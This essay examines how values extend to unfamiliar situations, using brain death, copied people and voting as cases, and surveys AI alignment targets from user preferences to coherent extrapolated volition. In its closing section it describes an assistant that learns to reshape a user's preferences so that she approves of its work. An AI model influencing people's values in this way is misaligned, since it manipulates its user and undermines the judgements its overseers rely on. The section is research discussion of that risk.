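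Splintering can happen when people learn that their model of the world was wrong, even if the world itself hasn't changed. People can also enter a strange environment without needing new concepts.

### Why values are harder to extend than theories

Scientists can give up a concept that has stopped being useful. They refined the idea of heat but dropped vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special life force, and biology improved. Armstrong argues that people can't do this with the concepts in their values. Someone who wants to prevent suffering can't delete "suffering" from the goal when they encounter a confusing new kind of mind, because the goal would then be empty. They have to redefine the concept and extend it.

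Observation is also less useful for correcting values than for correcting theories. With unlimited evidence and computing power, an agent could in principle find out which theory predicts best, but it would still have to make moral choices about how to extend its values.

But people do sometimes drop a concept from their morality. Honour, one of Armstrong's own examples, once governed duels and marriages, and many societies now rely on it much less. They could give it up partly because they had other reasons to care about what it protected, such as honesty and physical safety. So Armstrong's argument applies most strongly to things people value for their own sake. When a concept is only a proxy, people can drop it and return to what it stood for, if they still know what that was.

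### De Blanc's method for translating a goal

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposes a way to carry a goal from an old model to a new one. Each model consists of a finite list of states, the probability that a given action will lead from one state to another, and the probability of each observation in each state. The method looks for a map φ that matches each new state s with one or more old states t. The value of the new state is then the average value of the old states it corresponds to:

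U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t).

The sum runs over all the old states, and φ(t | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state t. To find φ, the method also looks for a second map, from old states to new ones. With both maps, it can translate a state from either model into the other, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back. It looks for the pair of maps that makes these predictions, and predictions of what the agent will observe, as close as possible to those of the model the state came from.

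In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers the corridor has five cells. A computer search for the best maps matched the cells as follows. The third column gives the new values for the goal of standing at the right end, and the last column gives the values under the same map for an agent that had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells.

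| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal was old cell 4 | Value if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The first goal carries over perfectly, since the longer corridor also has a right end. The second is less clear, because old cell 3 was one step from the right end and two steps from the left, and those descriptions fit different cells in the longer corridor. The method favors new cell 4, where one step to the right still brings the end into view. But if the agent had wanted to be two steps from a door at the left end, it should go to new cell 3. Neither model contains the agent's reasons, so the method can't take them into account.

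De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is too slow for large models. It also doesn't cover an agent whose senses change. Even for the corridor, the search found several different solutions, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. Another difficulty for human values is that the map has to match every new state with some mixture of old ones, so it produces a value even for a state that resembles none of them. It would score a future in which humanity merges into a single mind, although people's values may not rank that future at all.

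Designers could avoid translation by stating a goal in terms of what the agent observes, since its observations stay the same kind of thing when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because an observation is only a proxy for what designers want to happen in the world. Even a goal that sounds exact may need translation. The LessWrong entry *ontology identification* considers a machine built to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The machine may revise its idea of what a carbon atom is.

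### How ventilators divided the concept of death

For most of history, a person's heart, breathing and brain stopped within minutes of each other, because the brain needs the blood that the heart and lungs supply, and breathing needs signals from the brain. Doctors could therefore use a stopped heart as the sign of death without asking which of these failures mattered. Mechanical ventilators changed this by keeping patients breathing without signals from the brain. By the late 1950s, hospitals had patients whose hearts kept beating although their brains had irreversibly stopped working. French physicians named the condition *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma.

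In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors should count these patients as dead. Beecher and colleagues (1968), in *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, set out what doctors should look for:

- The patient doesn't respond to anything, including intense pain.
- The patient makes no movements during at least an hour of observation, and doesn't try to breathe when doctors switch off the ventilator for three minutes.
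- The patient has no reflexes, and the pupils stay wide open in bright light.
- A recording of the brain's electrical activity is flat, which helps to confirm the diagnosis.

Doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out very low body temperature and sedative drugs, which can produce the same signs.

The committee also said that doctors should declare the patient dead before turning off the ventilator. Otherwise, it explained, they would be turning it off while the patient was still alive under existing law. In 1958 the Supreme Court of Arkansas had treated it as beyond dispute that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead."

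### Whose interests guided the new definition

The committee gave two reasons for a new definition. These patients placed a burden on their families, on hospitals and on other people who needed the beds, and "obsolete criteria" could lead to controversy over obtaining organs for transplants. Neither reason was a discovery about what death is.

In *Defining Death Anew*, Clinton (2025) explains why redefining death solved both problems. American doctors in 1968 had no generally accepted way to take a living comatose patient off a ventilator. No court established that a patient's representative could refuse such treatment until the Quinlan case in 1976. Transplant surgeons followed the *dead donor rule*, which allowed them to take vital organs only from people who had died. If these patients counted as dead, doctors could stop the ventilators and surgeons could remove organs while blood was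 still reaching them, without anyone giving up a rule against killing.

Doctors' fear of prosecution mattered too. In May 1968, surgeons in Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man with a severe brain haemorrhage, about 20 hours after he reached the hospital. His family had not consented, and they sued. The surgeons won in 1972 on the ground that the state of Tucker's brain meant he was already dead. In 1970, Kansas had become the first state to recognize brain death by statute, at the request of a university transplant programme.

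Historians disagree about how much transplants influenced the Harvard committee. *Brain-Dead Patients are not Cadavers*, a 2012 critique of brain death, reports that Wijdicks studied the historical documents and concluded that transplants were not the main motive. The committee did recommend that doctors involved in a transplant take no part in declaring the donor dead, though its stated reason was to avoid the *appearance* of self-interest.

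These interests help to explain why the committee changed the concept of death and not the rules, though it may well have been right that a patient with no brain function is dead. It could have argued instead that doctors may sometimes stop treating a living patient, a view that courts accepted a few years later. After that, hospitals had much less need of the new definition to free their beds, but transplant surgeons needed it as much as before.

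### Why the disagreement has continued

According to Clinton, there were three main positions in the 1970s on when a person is dead. The neonatologist Paul Byrne and his colleagues held that a brain that has stopped working might work again, so only a patient whose brain is physically destroyed is certainly dead. The philosopher Robert Veatch thought consciousness is what matters about a human being, so someone who has permanently lost it is dead even if they still breathe unaided. Others took a position between these two and required the whole brain to have stopped working, including the brain stem, which controls breathing.

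Each position keeps part of what everyone used to mean by death. Byrne's keeps the finality of death, Veatch's the loss of the person, and the whole-brain view stays closest to the death of the body as a working organism. Critics of Veatch pointed out that a frog without its forebrain is plainly alive. The philosopher Elizabeth Linehan added that treating a living human being as a corpse is a worse mistake than the reverse.

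The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law of 1980, adopted the whole-brain view. It counts people as dead if their circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or if "all functions of the entire brain" have. Its drafters did not specify how the two tests are related, because they wanted every state to adopt the same law and expected philosophical detail to reduce support. The neurologist James Bernat and two colleagues proposed a clearer version, in which all death is death of the brain and a stopped heart is only evidence of it. The commission that backed the model law considered this an unnecessary break with tradition.

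The drafters largely got the uniformity they wanted. The act is now law in 37 states, and *Death pluralism*, a 2023 article, counts at least 83 countries with procedures for determining brain death. But doctors can't reliably test every function of the brain, and some patients who are brain-dead by the usual tests still have a brain that regulates hormones. The organization responsible for the model law began revising it in 2020 and gave up in 2023 without agreement. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* lists some of the proposals, including one that would have allowed doctors to declare death even if hormone regulation continues. Some physicians wanted to abandon the idea of brain death, while some legal scholars had earlier recommended admitting that it is a legal fiction that gives doctors and courts a clear line between life and death.

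*An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* describes how New Jersey lets people with religious objections refuse a diagnosis of brain death. Doctors must then wait for the heart and breathing to stop before declaring death. In *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny...*, Ma (2026) describes two parents who sued to prevent a hospital from even checking whether their two-year-old daughter's brain had stopped working after she nearly drowned. The other half of the legal definition, that circulation has irreversibly stopped, is also hard to apply to some organ donors. If a donor counts as dead on that basis, it is awkward for surgeons to start circulation again. Stein (2026), in *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'*, reports that bioethicists still have doubts about a way of retrieving organs that keeps blood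 flowing through them, despite new guidelines meant to protect donors.

People still disagree about what "dead" should mean, even though doctors know far more about the brain than they did in 1968 and nearly everyone in these disputes agrees that surgeons shouldn't kill patients for their organs. This is much what we would expect from Armstrong's argument about observation.

### Copied people and digital minds

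Copying a person's mind into a computer would similarly separate features that go together in our concept of a person. Each person now has one body, one stream of experience, one set of memories and one legal identity. A copy would share the original's memories up to the moment of copying and then have experiences of its own. Both would remember buying the same house and getting married.

Consent also involves two conditions that could conflict if people can be copied. Suppose a woman agrees to let a company copy her so that the copy can do a year of tedious work. The copy wakes up remembering that she agreed. If consent means that a person decided freely and knew what the decision involved, the copy has arguably consented, since the decision is part of her past. If consent means that whoever bears the burden can refuse it, the copy hasn't consented until someone asks her and she is free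 to say no. These conditions rarely conflict today, because the person who signs the contract is the one who does the work.

In a study published in 2025, Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public about AI systems with subjective experience, meaning systems that feel something. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that such systems would exist by 2034, and the median member of the public gave 30%. More people supported protecting the welfare of such systems than opposed it, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. Both groups were divided over whether anyone should create these systems and what rights they should have.

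The respondents were judging minds they had only imagined, so their answers may change with experience, as opinion about IVF seems to have done. Even if people agreed that a system can feel, they would still have to decide how to count its copies. A person could be sure that each of a thousand copies suffers and still not know whether the copies should have a thousand votes.

People's answers may also depend on what the new case first reminds them of. In Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution*, a company makes semi-sentient teddy bears partly from cloned human brain tissue and gives them to shareholders as companions. Someone who thinks first of pets may find this acceptable, while someone who thinks first of servants who can't leave may not. Armstrong accepts that people's extensions of their values are contingent in this way, but argues that they don't tend to fail disastrously.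 His argument is more reassuring about single cases, which people can think over, than about a product that reaches millions of homes before anyone has thought of the comparison with servants.

### Can several extensions be equally faithful?

It is easy to invent extensions that agree with every past case. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, suggests that a person who wants a high bank balance might want it high only until the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length, and low after that. All their behaviour so far fits both versions. Armstrong replies that a real reversal like this should have left some trace, such as a plan to cash out, and that if there is no trace, we should ignore the possibility. This test is reasonable and rules out most of the possible extensions, but not those that rest on reasons people actually had.

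Suppose a town has 1,000 voters, and one of them makes 2,000 copies of herself. If every mind has a vote, she and her copies cast 2,001 of the 3,000 votes, enough to win every election. If each original voter shares one vote with their copies, her group has one vote in 1,000, and each member has about one two-thousandth of a vote. People have supported equal votes because everyone who lives under a government should have a say in it, and because nobody should be able to acquire extra power over others. The first reason favours a vote for every mind, and the second favours a shared vote. Both reasons are old and sincere, so neither rule distorts the original meaning of "one person, one vote".

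Armstrong suggests combining the rival extensions cautiously in such cases, for instance by adding their logarithms, so that no single one dominates. In the town, averaging the logarithms of the two answers would give a group of n identical voters √n votes. The 2,001 would then have about 45 votes out of 1,044, or 4%. But the woman would still gain power by copying herself, and each copy would have only about a forty-fifth of a vote. Filan points out a more basic problem: when the things that are good under one extension are exactly those that are bad under the other, there is nothing to combine. Armstrong agrees that mixing doesn't work well for directly opposed values, and describes it as a placeholder for a better method.

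Armstrong also mentions that we could avoid creating the troublesome cases. He says human rights have been fairly easy to extend because a clear gap separates humans from other animals, and that the fiercest disputes are about embryos and fetuses, where the boundary is unclear. If Neanderthals had survived, the concept would be harder to apply. Limiting the copying of people would similarly keep "one person, one vote" intact by preventing unclear cases. But it would restrict anyone who wants to be copied, and it would not address copies that already exist.

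An extension of a value can look more inevitable in hindsight than it was. Armstrong sees a fairly direct path from the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women, but many people who accepted the declaration thought it was consistent with keeping women from voting. Armstrong also says that if people rebuilt a legal idea of equality from their basic feelings about fairness, they might arrive at a different one.

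When several extensions are faithful to the old value, we need other considerations to choose among them. Linehan's point about corpses also applies to copies. If ignoring a mind that suffers is worse than protecting a program that feels nothing, then uncertainty about whether a copy can suffer favours protecting it, although protecting millions of programs could burden people who certainly do suffer. The history of brain death is a reason to ask who gains from each definition and whether anyone who would lose helps choose it. For example, a company that sells the labour of copies would benefit from the view that a copy consented before she existed.

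It also matters whether everyone has to follow the same extension. New Jersey can let people choose between two definitions of death because the choice mostly affects the patient and the family, although it may also affect who gets a hospital bed or an organ. If people could be copied, a town would need a single rule for how many votes the copies get, because the number would affect every other voter.

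## Choosing between actual and idealized human judgement as the AI's target

Suppose the town with 1,000 voters uses an AI system to run its elections, and one voter has just made 2,000 copies of herself. The system has to decide how many ballots to issue, and its decision will depend on the alignment target its designers chose years earlier, when nobody could copy a person.

### Five candidate targets

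| Target | What the system would do about the copies | Main weakness in a new situation |
|---|---|---|
| What people now ask for or prefer | Poll the voters and follow the result | Voters may have no settled view, and the system must first decide whether to poll the copies |
| The norms of its role | Apply the electoral law and refer any gaps to the council | The norms may not cover the case |
| Values gathered by context | Look up what people thought mattered most in similar cases | Someone has to decide which cases are similar |
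| Idealized values | Estimate what people would want if they knew more and had reflected | Different ways of idealizing people may give different answers |
| Whatever is in fact right | Work out the fair number of votes | Nobody can check the answer |

Present preferences are the easiest of these to work with. Dale and Saad note that social scientists have established ways to measure them and that machine-learning methods can extract them, though this doesn't make them the right target. Serving them faithfully can also do harm. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) imagine a system that helps a user win votes for a political party. Under pressure from rival campaigns, it might develop propaganda so persuasive that it damages everyone's ability to think about politics. The order of the questions may also affect people's answers, as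 it did in the trolley cases. A poll that begins by asking whether copies are people may get a different result from one that begins by asking whether anyone should be able to buy an election.

A human election official applies the law rather than taking a poll, and refers cases the law doesn't cover to a court or the council. An AI system could likewise follow the norms of its role, whether as an official, a translator or a tutor. These norms are public, and people have corrected many of them after seeing what went wrong. But people developed them for human officials, who work slowly and can go to prison for fraud. A system that registered a million copies in an afternoon might obey every rule and still cause what the rules were meant to prevent. In cases the norms don't cover, the official is often required to stop and ask, which is safer than guessing but leaves the council to find an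 answer some other way.

Klingefjord and colleagues want to collect something more specific than preferences or abstract words such as "freedom". Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that matter to them for more than practical reasons. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion is a value in this sense. A chatbot interviews people about a particular question, such as how to handle disobedient children, and records their criteria on "values cards". Participants then say which of two cards is wiser in that context. The results form a *moral graph*, in which each entry names a context, a value and a wiser value.

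They tried the method on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive questions, one about abortion. About 89% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often rose to the top, although nobody had defined in advance who counted as an expert.

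Klingefjord and colleagues want the values they collect to transfer to situations nobody has seen. Criteria probably transfer better than rules. The rule "one person, one vote" doesn't settle what to do about copies of a person, but both reasons behind it, giving everyone a say and giving no one extra power, still apply to them. However, the graph can't rank these reasons in a context where nobody has compared them. Some participants also knew from experience what it is like to need advice about abortion, but no one will have comparable experience when someone copies herself for the first time.

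An AI that could follow an instruction to do whatever is right would get the right answer in every environment. Dale and Saad describe this approach as leaving the ethical theorizing to the AI. But moral terms are hard to measure or define formally, and evolutionary debunking arguments give people some reason to doubt that they would recognize the moral truth. If the AI concluded that each copy deserved a third of a vote, the council couldn't tell whether that was true.

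Idealization is attractive because it starts from people's own values and tries to correct their mistakes.

### Ideal-adviser theories

Philosophers developed idealization as an account of what is good for a person. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post by Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88, traces the idea back to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. Someone who wants to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, won't benefit from drinking it. So perhaps what is good for a person is what they would want if they were fully informed. But someone going to the cinema benefits from looking up when the film starts, even though a fully informed version of them wouldn't want to look it up, because they would already know.

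The philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by asking what the informed version would want the actual person to want. In his account, the informed version has full and vivid knowledge of the person and their circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) is an influential defence of a similar account of people's reasons for acting. These are called ideal-adviser theories because the informed version advises the actual person.

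### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, turned a similar idea into a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is to take A, but in another sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this his *volition*. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the idea to all of humanity. The AI predicts what people would want after four changes:

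1. They know more. Fred learns which box contains the diamond.
2. They think faster. Someone who planned to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks finds a simpler way after another week's thought.
3. They are more like the people they wish they were. Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others, but he really just hates Steve. He also believes hatred is never a good reason to kill. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so it isn't part of his volition.
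4. They have "grown up farther together", because people learn from each other and wouldn't develop normally if they reflected alone.

The AI then looks for wishes that many people share and considers how reliable its predictions are. Yudkowsky calls unpredictability *spread*, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the prediction to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B as soon as he saw inside it, so the distance is short. He would not understand a wish at a long distance.

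Under this approach, a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people can outweigh a weak, muddled wish held by 60%. The AI also needs more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, an early version of the AI should ask a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

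Yudkowsky intended CEV as a starting point, not as a permanent government. Its main purpose is to find out what system people would want to run next, and that system might not involve extrapolation. This is why he didn't want to start by giving each person a separate AI that served their volition. A collective procedure could still result in individuals being left alone, whereas starting with separate AIs would provide no way to revise the rules between them.

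### Who counts, and who checks the result

Yudkowsky would extrapolate the values of the humans alive when the AI starts and let them decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. Alignment Forum's page on CEV defends this as a simple boundary that people can agree on. It adds that animals wouldn't need to be included directly, because a minority of people who cared strongly about them could outweigh a majority with little interest in hurting them.

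In the town, it is hard to decide whose volitions the system should extrapolate. If it includes everyone, the woman and her copies supply 2,001 of the 3,000 volitions. They might not all agree, but she could still gain influence over the extrapolation by copying herself, just as she could over an ordinary election. If the system leaves the copies out, the people who decide whether copies count are the ones who would lose power by including them. Reflection may persuade them to include the copies, but someone has to choose the starting group before anyone reflects.

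It is also hard to decide whether anyone should see the result before the AI acts on it. Yudkowsky expects that some of it would horrify people today even if it were good, much as America in 2000 would have horrified Americans in 1800. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. The judge could catch a technical disaster, but would be an ordinary person reacting to an extremely unfamiliar world, and idealization was supposed to reduce reliance on such reactions.

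Even the bargaining rules matter. One way to combine conflicting volitions is to let representatives negotiate, with the understanding that if talks fail, one person chosen at random decides everything. On the Alignment Forum page, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing a flaw in this rule. Suppose nearly everyone rates a good future at 1, an empty one at 0 and a hellish one at −100, and that 1% of people sincerely want to create the hellish one. If talks fail, the others can expect

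0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

An empty future would be better for them than that, so the 1% could demand all the resources in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky accepted the point and wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, perhaps including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV.

### Can an ideal adviser exist?

In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel raised four objections to ideal-adviser theories, and Muehlhauser and crazy88 consider how far they apply to CEV. The first is that a person's outlook changes over time, so the idealized version of someone at 20 may disagree with the idealized version of the same person at 60. If some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one makes it hard to judge another fairly, the adviser would have to live each life, forget it, and finally remember them all. The second objection is that remembering a life as a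 monk alongside a life as a soldier may be nothing like having lived only as a monk. The third is that this process might drive the adviser insane. The fourth is that an adviser who had known a far better existence might conclude that the actual person was better off dead.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 propose a parliament to answer the first three objections. The AI would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different ages and developing along different paths, and let them vote and trade. No single version would have to live every life. The fourth objection still stands, and the parliament raises new difficulties. For instance, if most paths led to madness, many randomly chosen members would be mad. But Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that CEV has an easier task than the philosophical theories. Those theories define what is good for a person, so they have to work in every case,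 whereas CEV only has to estimate it well enough to lead to a good future.

Connie Rosati raised a different problem in 1995. According to a review of her paper (Norlin, 1995), an idealized adviser would need emotional capacities that the actual person may lack. Someone without empathy may not care what an empathetic version of themselves would want, just as a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover would. Rosati also doubted that one adviser could appreciate both a life of sympathy for others and a life of deliberate insensitivity, since each requires a different personality. An adviser flexible enough to appreciate both might have no character of its own on which to base a preference.

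Norlin replies that Rosati hasn't shown such an adviser to be impossible, and that her arguments apply only to *full* information, not to an adviser who knows everything the actual person is capable of knowing. This limit is useful for AI designers too. Predicting what Fred would want after seeing inside the boxes raises none of Rosati's problems, which arise when the predicted Fred is someone the real Fred could never become.

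### Why idealize at all?

David Enoch's 2005 paper *Why Idealize?* questions the purpose of idealization. It makes sense to check your watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on your watch. If your watch *determined* the time, whatever it showed would be correct, even with a bad battery. Enoch argued that, in the same way, there is a reason to improve the conditions in which people's desires form if those desires are merely evidence of what is good. If their desires determine what is good, he saw no reason to prefer idealized desires to actual ones.

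Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that information lets people respond to what an option is really like. When testing which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, we might have them rinse their mouth between samples or change the order. These steps help them react to the ice cream rather than to the toothpaste they used earlier, and we can take them without believing in a correct favourite that exists apart from the person's tastes. Enoch was unconvinced and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

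Sobel's reply is a good reason for the first step of CEV, since seeing inside the boxes lets Fred respond to what they contain. It gives less support to the third step, because reducing Fred's hatred doesn't teach him anything about Steve. Yudkowsky would reduce it because Fred himself wishes he were less hateful, but Smith had argued in *The Moral Problem* that if reasons come from desires, a desire about one's desires has no priority over a stronger ordinary one. Most people would still want an AI to side with Fred's better nature. That is defensible, but it is a moral choice that we still have to make when we extrapolate his values.

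### Carlsmith on choosing an idealization

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that many idealizations are possible and that no neutral standard determines which is right. Suppose an altruist learns that a certain novel turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. Whether the altruist "really" values egoism or altruism then depends on whether their idealized self has read the novel. The altruist would see the change as brainwashing before reading it and as a revelation afterward.

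One of the three ways to choose that Carlsmith considers is to insist on full information. But a being that knew everything would have a vast mind, which Carlsmith imagines as the size of a galaxy. It might beg people to fill the universe with patterns of light whose value they couldn't understand. Full information also may not settle conflicts between a person's values. Someone who can't tell from today's facts whether to care more about fairness or loyalty may not be able to tell from all the facts either.

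Another way is to idealize people using the procedure they currently favor. But people disagree about how to reflect, and some would choose to lock in their current beliefs and never learn that these were false. The remaining option is to use whatever procedure their idealized selves would choose, which is circular. It also rules out very little, since a brainwashed person may approve of the brainwashing.

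Carlsmith concludes that people have to decide for themselves how much authority to give their hypothetical selves. An individual can do this gradually, by reading a few chapters and seeing what happens, but the designers of a powerful AI would be deciding for everyone, possibly only once.

Idealization can also take the judge out of distribution. It is meant to correct judgements that people make in unfamiliar circumstances, but a person who has thought for a thousand years, or merged with ten copies of themselves, is in circumstances that no human has experienced. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who cares about hunting well and becoming chief with a computer scientist who wonders how a large random pattern in a mathematical game will develop. If an AI extrapolated the hunter-gatherer far enough, it might arrive at someone like the computer scientist.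 The result could be good, but we couldn't infer that just because the extrapolation started with the hunter-gatherer.

### Humans reflecting in a protected setting

Wei Dai's proposal keeps the idealized judges closer to ordinary life. Human emulations, which are detailed computer simulations of people's brains, would live together in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment. The AI would aim to follow the conclusions the group reached after reflection. The emulations wouldn't face strange circumstances before they were ready, and nobody outside could manipulate them.

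Running such a group would probably take far too much computing power, so Dai suggested that the AI could start by learning from actual people, treating what it learned only as evidence of what the protected group would conclude. If actual people later became corrupted, the AI might by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out the group's conclusions directly. Suppose the copies in the town hired a skilled manipulator to campaign for them, and he won over the council. A system that followed the council would make the same mistake, but Dai's system would at least have a reason not to.

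Rohin Shah objected that he would often trust real people in the new circumstances more than idealized people reasoning about them from afar. For example, a council member who has lived next door to two of the copies may know something that a resident of a quiet virtual village doesn't.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered that the idealized people could choose any experience they thought would improve their views. Unlike real people, they wouldn't have to rush because of competition or miss an experience because the technology didn't exist. They could live among copies for ten years before deciding anything. Shah agreed that he had misunderstood the purpose of the protection, which was to let people have difficult experiences when they were ready. But he added that some experiences are both informative and terrible. An idealized judge would probably refuse to be tortured,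 even if people who hadn't been tortured were poor judges of how bad it is.

Christiano's answer works for experiences that people can recognize as useful beforehand. It is less helpful with Carlsmith's novel, because the group would have to decide whether reading it was education or corruption. Participants in the discussion also pointed out that the emulations might realize they were in a simulation and behave differently, or might selfishly favour themselves over the people they represented. The proposal has a further drawback for the town, because emulations are copied people and would have a personal interest in how many votes copies get.

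### Would reflection converge?

The choice among idealizations would matter less if they all led to the same result. Dai raised this possibility in the title of an Alignment Forum post, *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*. A *basin of attraction* is a set of starting points from which a process reaches the same end point, as rain that falls anywhere in a valley ends up in the same river. If human values lay in a broad basin, small errors in the starting point or the procedure would correct themselves.

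A simple example shows what this depends on. Let w be the weight, from 0 to 1, that a voter gives to the idea that every mind should have a say, with the rest going to the idea that nobody should gain power by copying themselves. Anna starts at 0.55 and Ben at 0.45. Suppose that each round of reflection moves a person halfway toward 0.6, perhaps because there are good arguments on both sides that everyone eventually hears. After four rounds, Anna and Ben are both at about 0.59 or 0.60. Now suppose instead that people mostly find arguments for the view they already lean toward, so that each round changes w to

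w² / (w² + (1 − w)²).

Anna and Ben began almost in agreement, but after four rounds they are near opposite extremes, with Anna at 0.96 and Ben at 0.04.

Nobody knows whether reflection would lead people to agree, and the answer may differ between questions. When people learn which box contains the diamond, they quickly agree. But philosophers have had centuries to reflect on whether consequences or rules should come first, and they still disagree. This doesn't show that wiser people would disagree too, but it makes convergence harder to assume.

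Agreement also wouldn't prove that reflection had gone well. People's moral opinions affect their standing with others, so a group reflecting together might converge on whatever earned its members the most respect. Different lines of reflection might also lead people to the same persuasive but mistaken argument. In either case, the people who agreed would have no way to tell that their reflection had gone wrong.

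Partial convergence is more plausible. Carlsmith doubts that many of a person's possible idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible or fill the universe with helium. Probably very few would approve of torturing the copies for fun. People may be able to agree on many things to avoid without agreeing on a best future, which fits Yudkowsky's suggestion that an AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

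In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that human values don't define a single, fixed target. People's values conflict, and results in the mathematics of voting suggest that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement for combining them. People's behaviour is incomplete evidence of their values, which also change, sometimes because of AI. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling accept that people's values differ, but propose aligning AI with principles that a fair process produces. Großmann considers this more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but replies that the problem then becomes how to define a fair process. The town would have that problem, since its people would disagree about whether a fair process includes the copies.

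This is a strong argument against expecting to find a single correct target that designers can then stop worrying about, but it doesn't show that every target is equally good. For example, several ways of dividing votes between a woman and her copies may be reasonable, but selling the votes to the highest bidder is not. When several targets are acceptable, designers can choose partly on other grounds, such as whether people can understand the target and correct it later.

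### Matching the target to the AI's power

Dale and Saad suggest that the right target may depend on what an AI system can affect. If a personal assistant can significantly affect only its user, there may be nothing wrong with following that person's preferences. It can correct simple factual mistakes, for example by telling Fred that the diamond is in the other box. Yudkowsky thinks that a person helping a friend shouldn't extrapolate beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at predicting each other's deeper wishes and too eager to interfere with others "for their own good". The same limit is sensible for an assistant. The user still needs some protection from products that exploit their wants, as the trial of AI companions showed. An assistant that can harm other people also needs rules that its user can't override.

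For systems that act for many people, such as the town's election system, the norms of their role are a better guide. Those norms specify whom the system answers to and when it should refer a question elsewhere. Values gathered by context can help the council fill gaps in the norms, especially if the interviews include copies and people who have lived with them. For systems that act on behalf of democratic bodies or companies, Dale and Saad suggest combining stakeholders' preferences. The designers of such a system still have to decide who the stakeholders are, since a method of combining preferences can't determine that.

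An AI that could shape the whole future shouldn't depend on one person's preferences, or on what most people want when it starts. People's present judgements are least reliable about the circumstances such a system could create. The best reason anyone has given for letting it act on something other than those judgements is that it would follow people's idealized values, but nobody has yet specified a procedure for finding those values that deserves that much trust. The Alignment Forum page itself says CEV is too difficult a target for a first attempt at advanced AI, and recommends giving the first system limited tasks instead.

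In the meantime, designers can use idealization on a smaller scale, to find objections that people would recognize once they heard them. If the town's council were about to give every copy a full vote, the system could warn that someone with enough money could buy the next election. It could also warn that giving copies no vote would leave 2,000 people living under a government they had no say in. The council members could check both warnings themselves without trusting a prediction about who they would be in a thousand years.

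## Choosing between earlier and later values when the AI changes them

The council members in the town can check the AI system's warnings about copies. But reading its advice every week for a year may change what they care about. A member who thought copies had no claim to a vote may come to think they obviously do. If the council approves of the system's work after that, it is judging partly by values that the system helped to produce. Older technologies such as the washing machine also changed people's values, but a washing machine didn't adjust its behaviour according to how its owner responded.

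### A reward function that changes

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. The assistant has to act on either her earlier wishes or her later ones. It may also have learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. In that case, Alice would end up content with a diet that would have horrified her at first.

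The standard mathematical model of an AI's decisions is a Markov decision process. The AI observes the state of the world, takes an action that changes the state, and receives a reward according to a fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change as well. They write θ for a person's *cognitive state*, meaning everything that affects how the person evaluates the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action now affects both the next state of the world and the next θ, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The AI maximizes a total of the form

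Σ R_θ(s, a, s′),

where the sum runs over all the steps, a is the action, and s and s′ are the states of the world before and after it. With a single fixed reward function, this would be a complete instruction. Here, someone still has to decide which θ judges each step.
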